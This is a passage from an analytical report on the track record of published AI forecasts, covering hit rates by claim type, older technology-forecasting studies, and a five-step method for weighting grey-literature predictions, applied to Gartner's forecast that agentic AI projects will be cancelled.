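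Effect claims failed most often, with none of the eight resolvable ones coming true on time, compared with 33% of event claims (15 of 45), 34% of adoption claims (10 of 29) and 48% of capability claims (12 of 25). If all 107 resolved predictions had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all eight effect claims failing would have been about 3%. The other gaps could easily be luck, since the 95% intervals for capability claims (30% to 67%) and adoption claims (20% to 53%) overlap. Under the State of AI team's own verdicts, capability claims still have the highest success rate, at 56%, and effect claims the lowest.

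Of the 44 predictions that failed and have not come true since, 43 were for events that did not happen in time. The exception is the forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. This imbalance is partly due to the format, because a claim that something will happen by 2025 cannot fail by being too cautious. For example, OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" counts as correct although it was far too modest.

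The cases above suggest four hypotheses. The first two are that the direction of a change is easier to predict than its date, and that the effects of AI lag behind its capabilities. The other two, which the table supports less well, are that predictions of adoption percentages fail mainly because nobody can check them, and that predictions of named deals and laws do worst.

### Direction and date

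Only 35% of the resolved predictions came true as worded by the deadline. Adding those that came true late raises this to 40%, and adding those rated partly right raises it to 59%. So forecasters got the direction right much more often than the full claim, though some of the partly right ratings were generous.

Only four of the 25 misses on the State of AI Report's regraded list are known to have come true later, so the report's own explanation for its misses, "Timing, more than direction", is too generous. The true number may be higher, since nobody systematically goes back to old misses, but many of the predictions were not just early.

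Failed capability claims have also been more likely to come true late than failed adoption claims. Three of the nine failed capability claims came true after the deadline, but none of the 15 failed adoption claims is known to have done so. The forecast that machines would write 20% of business content may be an exception, but nobody measures the share. Millions of people ride in driverless taxis, but the numbers of cars and rides are still below what was promised.

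### Effects that lag, or never arrive

Hinton and Schmidt each made predictions about what AI could do and about the workers it would replace, and both were much more accurate about what it could do.

Saying that effects "lag" assumes that they will arrive. So far only Altman's forecast about agents, which came true for software companies in 2026, gives much support for that assumption. Most of the other effects could be late or could never happen.

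The zero also partly reflects how extreme the published claims were. Forecasters predicted 80% fewer missing people, a 50% rise in productivity and the replacement of most programmers. A prediction that AI would help programmers release 10% more software might well have come true, but none of these sources made one. Small effects are also hard to detect, and Gartner's modest forecast of extra jobs in 2020 was impossible to check. Forecasters who want their predictions to be checkable therefore have a reason to predict large effects, which are the least likely to happen within a year or two.

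### Percentages nobody can check

For adoption claims as a whole, the third hypothesis is wrong. Fifteen were misses and nine were unresolvable. It does better with the 15 adoption claims that state a percentage or a fraction:

| Adoption claims | Checked | Hits | Partials | Misses | Unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a percentage or fraction | 15 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Without one | 23 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

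Claims with precise numbers were harder to resolve, seemingly because of who published them. All six unresolvable percentages came from Gartner, Forrester or Deloitte, whose forecasts covered things like "customer service operations" that no survey counts in the same way.

The four percentage forecasts from other forecasters were all judged. In 2021, for example, the State of AI Report predicted that the programming tool JAX would grow from 1% to 5% of new code repositories "as measured by PapersWithCode", a website that tracks research code. JAX stayed below 1%, so the forecast failed, but it was easy to check because it named its source. Amodei named no source, and his forecast could be judged only because the real figure was so far from 90%.

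### Deals and governments

Named deals and laws did not do worst, because effect claims did. They did do worse than other events.

| Event claims | Checked | Hits | Partials | Late hits | Other misses | Strict hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals, funding and valuations | 19 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 32% |
| Laws and governments | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| Other events, such as product launches | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 44% |

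Takeovers were especially hard to predict. Three predictions depended on companies buying AI or chip start-ups, and none came true in time. The only correct takeover forecast was that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm. Similarly, one of the two correct predictions about governments was that global AI governance would make little progress.

Getting a third of predictions about deals right may take more skill than getting half of predictions about capabilities right, because deals have a lower base rate.

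### Overhyped and underestimated

The complaint that AI is overhyped is mostly right about adoption and effects. In those two rows, all 22 outright misses were predictions of more use or more change than happened.

The opposite complaint, that people underestimated AI progress, is mostly about capabilities. The evidence comes from forecasters who gave numbers, which could turn out too high or too low. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI at the Olympiad, for example, and AI researchers did the same on famous mathematics problems. Panels and surveys were often too pessimistic about what AI could do, while executives and consultants were often too optimistic about what it would change.

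Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks its survey results largely support this. It points out that tasks in the machine-learning test RE-Bench are tidy, with quick feedback and few jobs running in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A good score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do the whole job. Forecasters also had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

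Revenue is an exception to this split. It measures how much customers buy, yet the same respondents underestimated it by almost half. The three AI companies were earning $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025, only about 0.1% of American GDP. Sales can grow almost fivefold from such a small base without visibly affecting the economy, so forecasts could be much too low for revenue and much too high for economic change.

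### How older technology forecasts did

Researchers scored large sets of technology forecasts long before the current AI boom. The studies with the most forecasts used a rule based on the horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it predicts. A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the horizon on either side of that date:

$$|t_{\text{actual}} - t_{\text{predicted}}| \le 0.3\,(t_{\text{predicted}} - t_{\text{made}})$$

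This rule gives some unusual results for AI forecasts. Schmidt's one-year forecast about mathematicians would count as a success, because it came true about three months late and the rule allows 3.6. Amodei's six-month forecast had less than two months of leeway and would still fail. OpenAI expected significant discoveries from 2028, and they came in 2026. If treated as a forecast for 2028, that would also fail, because early events count as misses under the rule.

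*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, was the lead analyst on a larger follow-up for the US Department of Defense. The analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, then assessed 16 documents from 1964 to 2000 in the same way. Their forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel.

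Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a much looser test. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true. A technology counted if anyone in a developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally.

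#### Horizon

Fye and colleagues found that shorter forecasts were more accurate. According to Kott and Perconti, the success rate in that study was 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. But Mullins found no such decline among long forecasts. Their success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

Kott and Perconti's own forecasts scored an average of 0.76 out of 1, although they looked 20 years or more ahead. Much of that high score is probably due to the test. A forecast passes if the technology exists somewhere, even if it arrived early, so the test treats every forecast like a claim about capability. A prediction that driverless taxis would exist by 2021 would pass because of Waymo's small service, even though Ford, Lyft and General Motors all broke their promises.

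The AI cases differ from Fye's result. After regrading, the State of AI team's one-year predictions have a hit rate of 38%, about the same as the older forecasts with horizons of up to ten years. A short horizon doesn't seem to have helped, probably because forecasters choose bolder claims when the deadline is close, since predictions that everybody already expects would not attract many readers.

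#### Method

In Mullins's 2018 study, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. The study concludes that every method beat guessing, which its numbers don't support. Its test rejected a method only if it did clearly worse than chance, so expert opinion passed with 17%. All but one of the checked expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

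Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls these estimates of random guessing unconvincing, even though the foundation funded the study they come from. It concludes that scoring old forecasts teaches little, because most of them have no probabilities, no baseline and no clear incentive for accuracy. Those are also the main weaknesses of the yearly AI lists.

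Extending past trends has a mixed record in predicting AI. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat a simple trend rule, but extending past growth greatly underestimated AI revenue in 2025. Fye and colleagues offer a more useful distinction: experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen, and numerical methods are best at predicting *when*. The car companies' forecasts fit this well, since they correctly predicted driverless taxis but were years off on the date.

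#### Subject

The old forecasts and the AI cases agree most clearly that accuracy varies with subject. Fye's group found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain why. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Among Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, average accuracy was 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects.

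Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967. AI test scores have also improved steadily, which would explain why capability claims do best in the pooled table.

Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's 2018 study, with 18% succeeding compared with 37% of technology forecasts. That matches the poor results for claims about AI's effects, but 90% of the economic forecasts used scenarios or models instead of simple trends, so the method may partly explain the low success rate.

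Kott and Perconti also found it much easier to judge whether a technology was ready than how widely people had adopted it. They recommend grading readiness, because adoption also depends on markets and competitors. Of the 13 unresolvable AI claims, nine were about adoption and one was about capability.

Vague wording also made forecasts hard to check in the older studies. Mullins could not check 43% of the usable forecasts, partly for lack of time. One forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Gartner's 2018 forecast about customer service chatbots was also already true on a loose reading.

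#### Too early or too late

Both Fye's group and Mullins concluded that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But almost all the failed AI predictions in the pooled table were too early or too bold.

Some of this difference comes from how Mullins measured error. A forecast's error in years can be measured only if the event eventually happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the 2018 study. The other 187 include events that still had not happened by 2018, and counting those as late would make the forecasts look much more optimistic. The AI surveys are more like the older forecasts than the claims in the table are, because the surveys made errors in both directions.

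Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked MIT Technology Review's yearly "breakthrough technologies" for errors and omissions. Only four of the picks had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies the magazine had not picked had become very large markets. The magazine itself counted seven of its nine recent AI trends as correct.

#### Predictions of human-level AI

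*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

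That conclusion was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column for "experts" actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Some people, including Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared the groups properly:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
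|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, but dates 10 to 25 years away were popular with all except the last. The AI Impacts surveys suggest a similar habit, as the predicted intervals stayed partly the same over the years.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady progress from many people's work, from insight, which is much harder to predict. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They took the problem's age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, and warned that any predicted date for it would need much wider error bars than a forecast of grind. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 14 years later, in November 2026, and the Lean community certified the proof as correct.

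## How much weight to give such predictions in a forecast

About a third of the published predictions checked above came true on time, so such predictions are useful evidence for a forecast of AI in 2027 but too unreliable to accept as they are. The five-step procedure below turns a published prediction into a probability. Its numbers come mostly from the small record in the earlier sections, so they are starting points that a forecaster can change.

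### What grey literature is good for

Grey literature is most useful for facts its producers already know. Companies announce revenue, spending plans and new systems long before researchers can write about them. Published revenue estimates showed by July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2026. OpenAI itself released the first public evidence of its strongest mathematics model, in a set of papers.

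A company's forecasts deserve less trust than its financial accounts. A company listed on an American stock exchange can be sued for misstating its revenue, but US securities law largely protects forecasts that carry a suitable warning.

Even a survey that is reliable about the present can mislead about the future. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that only about half as many then reported a reduction. In the new survey, 39% expect one in the coming year. It would be sensible to halve that figure too, although there is only one earlier comparison to support doing so.

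### Checklists, and what they leave out

Reviewers can judge grey literature with existing checklists such as Tyndall's *AACODS Checklist* (2010), which has six criteria: authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Under each, the reviewer answers questions such as whether the organisation is reputable, whether the document states its method and limits, and whether it has a date.

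According to *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (2019), the main guides to reviewing research in software engineering did not explicitly discuss grey literature until Vahid Garousi and colleagues wrote theirs. Their *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* contain 20 questions for scoring a source, each worth up to one point, and suggest 10 points as a possible threshold for including it.

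Neither checklist covers whether the producer's earlier predictions came true. Tyndall asks whether the author has published other work in the field, so a long list of failed forecasts would count in the author's favour. Both also give credit for citations or other signs of impact, so a claim can score higher because others have repeated it. Garousi and colleagues give a white paper one point for its type of outlet and a blog none, however accurate the blogger has been.

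Gartner's press release predicting that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 passes the 20-question assessment despite scoring zero for method, references, stated limits, objectivity, freedom from vested interest, support from data and discussion of related sources. It gains points because Gartner is well known, the analyst is an expert, and the release has a date, a clear aim and a great deal of impact. With half a point for its outlet, it totals 12.5, well above the threshold.

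This is a reasonable result for a literature review, where the reviewer wants to know what people in an industry are saying. A forecaster should also ask whether anyone could ever settle the claim, how many earlier claims the producer made, and how many of those came true.

### The five steps

Take an invented example. A newsletter predicts that "consolidation will sweep the AI chip industry" next year.

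#### 1. Rewrite the claim, or set it aside

The rewritten claim needs an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source that will show whether it came true. The newsletter's sentence could become "By 31 December 2027 a company will complete the purchase of an AI chip designer for more than $1 billion, according to a stock-exchange filing or a statement by both companies."

This is only one reading of "consolidation", and the newsletter's writer might reject it. But the forecaster has to choose a reading before a probability means anything. If no reading can be settled, as with Gartner's "erroneous outcomes", the claim should get no weight, though it can still suggest a better question.

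#### 2. Start from a base rate

The best base rate is how often the event itself happens. For chip companies, that means counting purchases of this size in recent years. If nobody has counted, the pooled record of published predictions is a rough substitute. About half of the predictions about capabilities came true on time, as did a third of those about adoption and events. Predictions of deals did slightly worse than the average event prediction, so 30% is a fair starting point for the chip example.

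These rates describe claims that somebody thought worth publishing, and they already reflect whatever foresight the average publisher has. They would be too high for an event the forecaster picked at random.

#### 3. Adjust for the source's record

Suppose that the newsletter has made three earlier predictions and all failed. Its hit rate is 0%, but nobody should conclude that its next prediction is certain to fail, since three is a tiny sample. The usual remedy is to pull a small record towards the average. The State of AI team's own hit rate of 48% can serve as the average, with the weight of ten predictions. A source with $h$ hits in $n$ predictions then gets

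$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{h + 10 \times 0.48}{n + 10}$$

With no hits in three predictions, the estimate is 4.8/13, or about 37%. With no hits in thirty, it would be 12%, because that many misses would be hard to attribute to luck.

The weight of ten is based on a guess that publishers' true hit rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would put roughly two-thirds of them between 33% and 63%. A forecaster who thinks publishers differ less would use a larger weight, which moves every publisher's estimated hit rate closer to the average.

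It is better to adjust the base rate by how the newsletter compares with an average source than to replace it with the adjusted rate, since the newsletter may have made easier or harder predictions than this one. The comparison uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The newsletter's rate of 37% means odds of 0.59 and the average source's 48% means odds of 0.92, so the odds for the newsletter's claims should be about 0.63 times the usual odds. The 30% base rate has odds of 0.43, and multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.27, or a probability of 21%.

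The 48% average may be too generous, because the team graded itself and the pooled rate across all publishers is 35%. Using 35% instead lowers the newsletter's adjusted rate to 27%, but the final probability only rises from 21% to 23%, because the newsletter still does worse than average by a similar factor.

#### 4. Correct the date

One option for statements by the heads of AI companies is Todd's rule of reading "six months" as six to 18 months, up to three times as long. Todd also estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, which implies multiplying that scenario's timelines by only 1.1 to 1.4.

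Todd's rule has little evidence behind it. He looked at 18 months of progress, which is also the top of his range, so a "six-month" prediction that needed two years would have looked still pending, not wrong. In 2015, Elon Musk promised complete self-driving in about two years. The rule would have extended that deadline to the end of 2021, and he missed that too.

The rule also assumes that the event will happen eventually. Of the 50 predictions in the pooled table that missed their deadlines, only six are known to have come true later. It therefore makes sense to stretch the date for a capability claim, but to treat most failed claims about adoption and effects as doubtful at any date. The chip example needs no change, because a company that does not buy a chip designer in 2027 may never buy one.

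#### 5. Do not count repetition as evidence

A new report should change a probability only as far as the report is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

Take a claim with a probability of 30% and a report that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. The odds double:

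$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 2 \approx 0.86 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{0.86}{1 + 0.86} \approx 46\%$$

If five such reports were independent, the odds would double five times:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 2^5 \approx 13.7 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{13.7}{1 + 13.7} \approx 93\%$$

If the last four copied the first, the probability is still 46%. Journalists will copy an interesting press release whether or not it is true, so each copy leaves the odds about the same.

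Repeated reports of the same finding are often hard to recognise because details change. On 17 November 2026, SnapLogic announced in *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) that the reason was unclear business value. The next day Hale wrote that over half of firms had abandoned "AI projects" over unclear goals, which sounds like a broader finding. Within a week Bacudo (2026) reported it again in *Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value*. A reader who saw all three might think that several studies agreed, but there was only one, announced by a company that sells software for connecting AI agents to business systems.

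### Gartner's 2027 cancellation forecast

The press release scored above is a good test because its deadline is still more than a year away and its claim is very popular.

Gartner's June 2025 prediction that more than 40% of agentic AI projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027 needs rewriting before a forecaster can decide how much weight to give it. Gartner did not say which projects it meant, what counts as cancelling one, or who would count. Even "agentic" is uncertain, since Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents had real ones and that the rest were renaming products such as chatbots. A survey could settle this version: "Of the AI agent projects under way in June 2025, companies will have ended more than 40% by 31 December 2027 without putting an agent into regular use." Nobody seems to have announced such a survey.

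Counting only projects from 2025 fits Anushree Verma's description of most projects "right now" as early experiments. But the headline could also refer to every agent project started before the end of 2027, and that reading changes the answer a great deal.

#### The base rate

Three of the earlier figures for abandoned or unfinished AI projects are close to half: S&P Global's 46%, and Gartner's 52% and "at least 50%". Infrastructure leaders reported a much lower rate of outright failure, 20%.

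Companies also let projects stall without cancelling them. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast on S&P Global's newer study, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) say that many projects are stuck in limited deployment. Allowing for this, a best guess is that companies will have cancelled about 47% of 2025 projects. The comparisons are loose, so the guess needs a wide margin, say a standard deviation of 12 points. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance that the true share exceeds 40% is then about 72%.

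Three of Gartner's seven resolved predictions above were hits. The formula in step 3 turns that record into 46%, almost the same as the average, so taking the source into account lowers the probability only slightly, to 70%.

#### The date

Todd's rule does not fit here because it corrects for AI leaders' optimism about progress, and a forecast of cancellations is pessimistic. The deadline also matters because projects that companies start in 2027 will have had little time to fail.

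Suppose that 47% of all agent projects eventually fail, that each failure takes a year, and that the number of new projects doubles every year. Half of all projects started by the end of 2027 would then be less than a year old, so companies would have cancelled only about 24% of the total. With the same margin of 12 points, the chance of passing 40% would fall below one in ten. The number of projects has probably been growing fast, since Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, though it stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

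#### Six copies and several surveys

The press has kept repeating Gartner's forecast that over 40% of agentic AI projects will be scrapped. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) named Gartner's report as its source. National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* changed "over 40%" to "most". In September 2026 the Japanese trade site DIGITAL X put the figure in the headline of a story about a Gartner talk. Two months later Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall*, presented the forecast, by then 17 months old, beside new spending data.

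Some articles have treated a poll as stronger evidence for Gartner's forecast than Gartner did. Gartner's press release mentions a January 2025 poll that asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organisations had invested in AI agents, and 39% said that they had invested nothing, were waiting or were unsure. Gartner did not describe the poll as the basis for its forecast. Yet Optimove, a marketing software company, wrote in a sponsored article on Search Engine Land that the forecast came from polling over 3,400 organisations, all of them "actively investing" in AI agents. AlgeriaTech, citing another trade site, then called the poll "a cross-section of the enterprises actually writing the checks" and concluded that the forecast was coming true largely as predicted.

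None of these six articles should change the probability.

Some surveys published since the forecast contain new data, but they measure different things. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) puts the share of organisations abandoning or rolling back AI initiatives at 18%. According to VentureBeat's *What MIT got wrong about AI agents*, the software review site G2 found that fewer than 2% of agents fail once deployed, a figure that excludes projects that ended before deployment.

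A share of companies can be much higher than the share of projects they cancelled. If a company has $n$ projects and cancels each with probability $p$, independently, the chance that it has cancelled at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table works backwards from two of the surveys to the share of projects that would produce their results.

| Projects per company | Share cancelled if 54% of companies have dropped one (SnapLogic) | Share withdrawn if 74% have done so (Digital Journal) |
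|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 74% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% |
| 5 | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 7% | 13% |

SnapLogic's survey is barely evidence for or against Gartner's forecast, because more than half of companies could easily have cancelled a project whether or not the forecast is right. The survey's 54% is a share of companies, so it would support the forecast only if the typical company had one project. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out projects that companies dropped for reasons other than unclear value.

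When the deadline comes, it will also be easy to confuse the older forecast with a newer one. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that "by 2027" 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous AI agents because of governance gaps that they found only after something had gone wrong. The percentage and the year are the same, but the newer forecast counts companies instead of projects. Digital Journal's 74% appeared a month later, so on a loose reading the newer forecast may already have been true when Gartner made it.

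#### An estimate

The forecast has about a 70% chance of coming true if it covers projects under way in 2025, and below 10% if it covers every project up to the deadline. Verma's explanation favours the 2025 reading, so that reading might get two-thirds of the weight, which gives about 50% for the forecast as published. Most of the uncertainty is about what Gartner meant.

The chance that Gartner will declare the forecast correct is higher, probably above 80% if the firm reports a result at all. Gartner declared its similar 2024 forecast correct without publishing a method. A forecaster betting on the claim should therefore check who will settle the bet. A company planning its own budget can ignore the dispute and assume it will drop about half of its early agent experiments.

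### Do old hit rates still apply?

The most serious objection to this procedure is that it uses the past to judge forecasts about a technology that is speeding up. Todd's forecasts were too low partly because he chose values between the old trend and the new one. Relying on a record from slower years could also lead a forecaster in 2026 to guess too low. Someone who discounted Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI mathematicians because technology executives had been wrong about cars would have made a bad mistake.

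This is right about capabilities. When progress speeds up, claims that would once have come true late are met on time, and a source known for optimism starts to look well informed. A forecaster should therefore check the latest results before discounting a capability claim. If recent scores are already close to the predicted level, the source's old record hardly matters.

The objection is weaker for predictions about adoption and effects. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, even though AI had improved greatly over that year. The share of organisations getting large gains also stayed at about 6%, while 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. So far, faster progress in the models has not brought company-wide effects much closer.

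Faster progress has not raised the hit rate of yearly lists either. The State of AI Report had its worst strict score, two hits in ten, on its predictions for the year to October 2026. The double conditions were partly responsible, but the score is no evidence that the old average is too low.

A practical compromise is to give older predictions less weight. If each year's predictions get half the weight of the next year's, the State of AI team's strict hit rate drops from 48% to 35%. But this shrinks the effective sample from 69 predictions to about 20, and the single bad year makes up half of it. Discounting older predictions more steeply makes the estimate more current but also more dependent on luck.

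Rapid AI progress could make Gartner's cancellation forecast too high or too low. Verma's 2025 argument that AI models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own is now much weaker. Better models may rescue projects that would have failed, but they also make it cheaper to start again. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. A company that can rebuild an agent in a few weeks has little reason to keep one from 2025, and every replacement could count as a cancellation.
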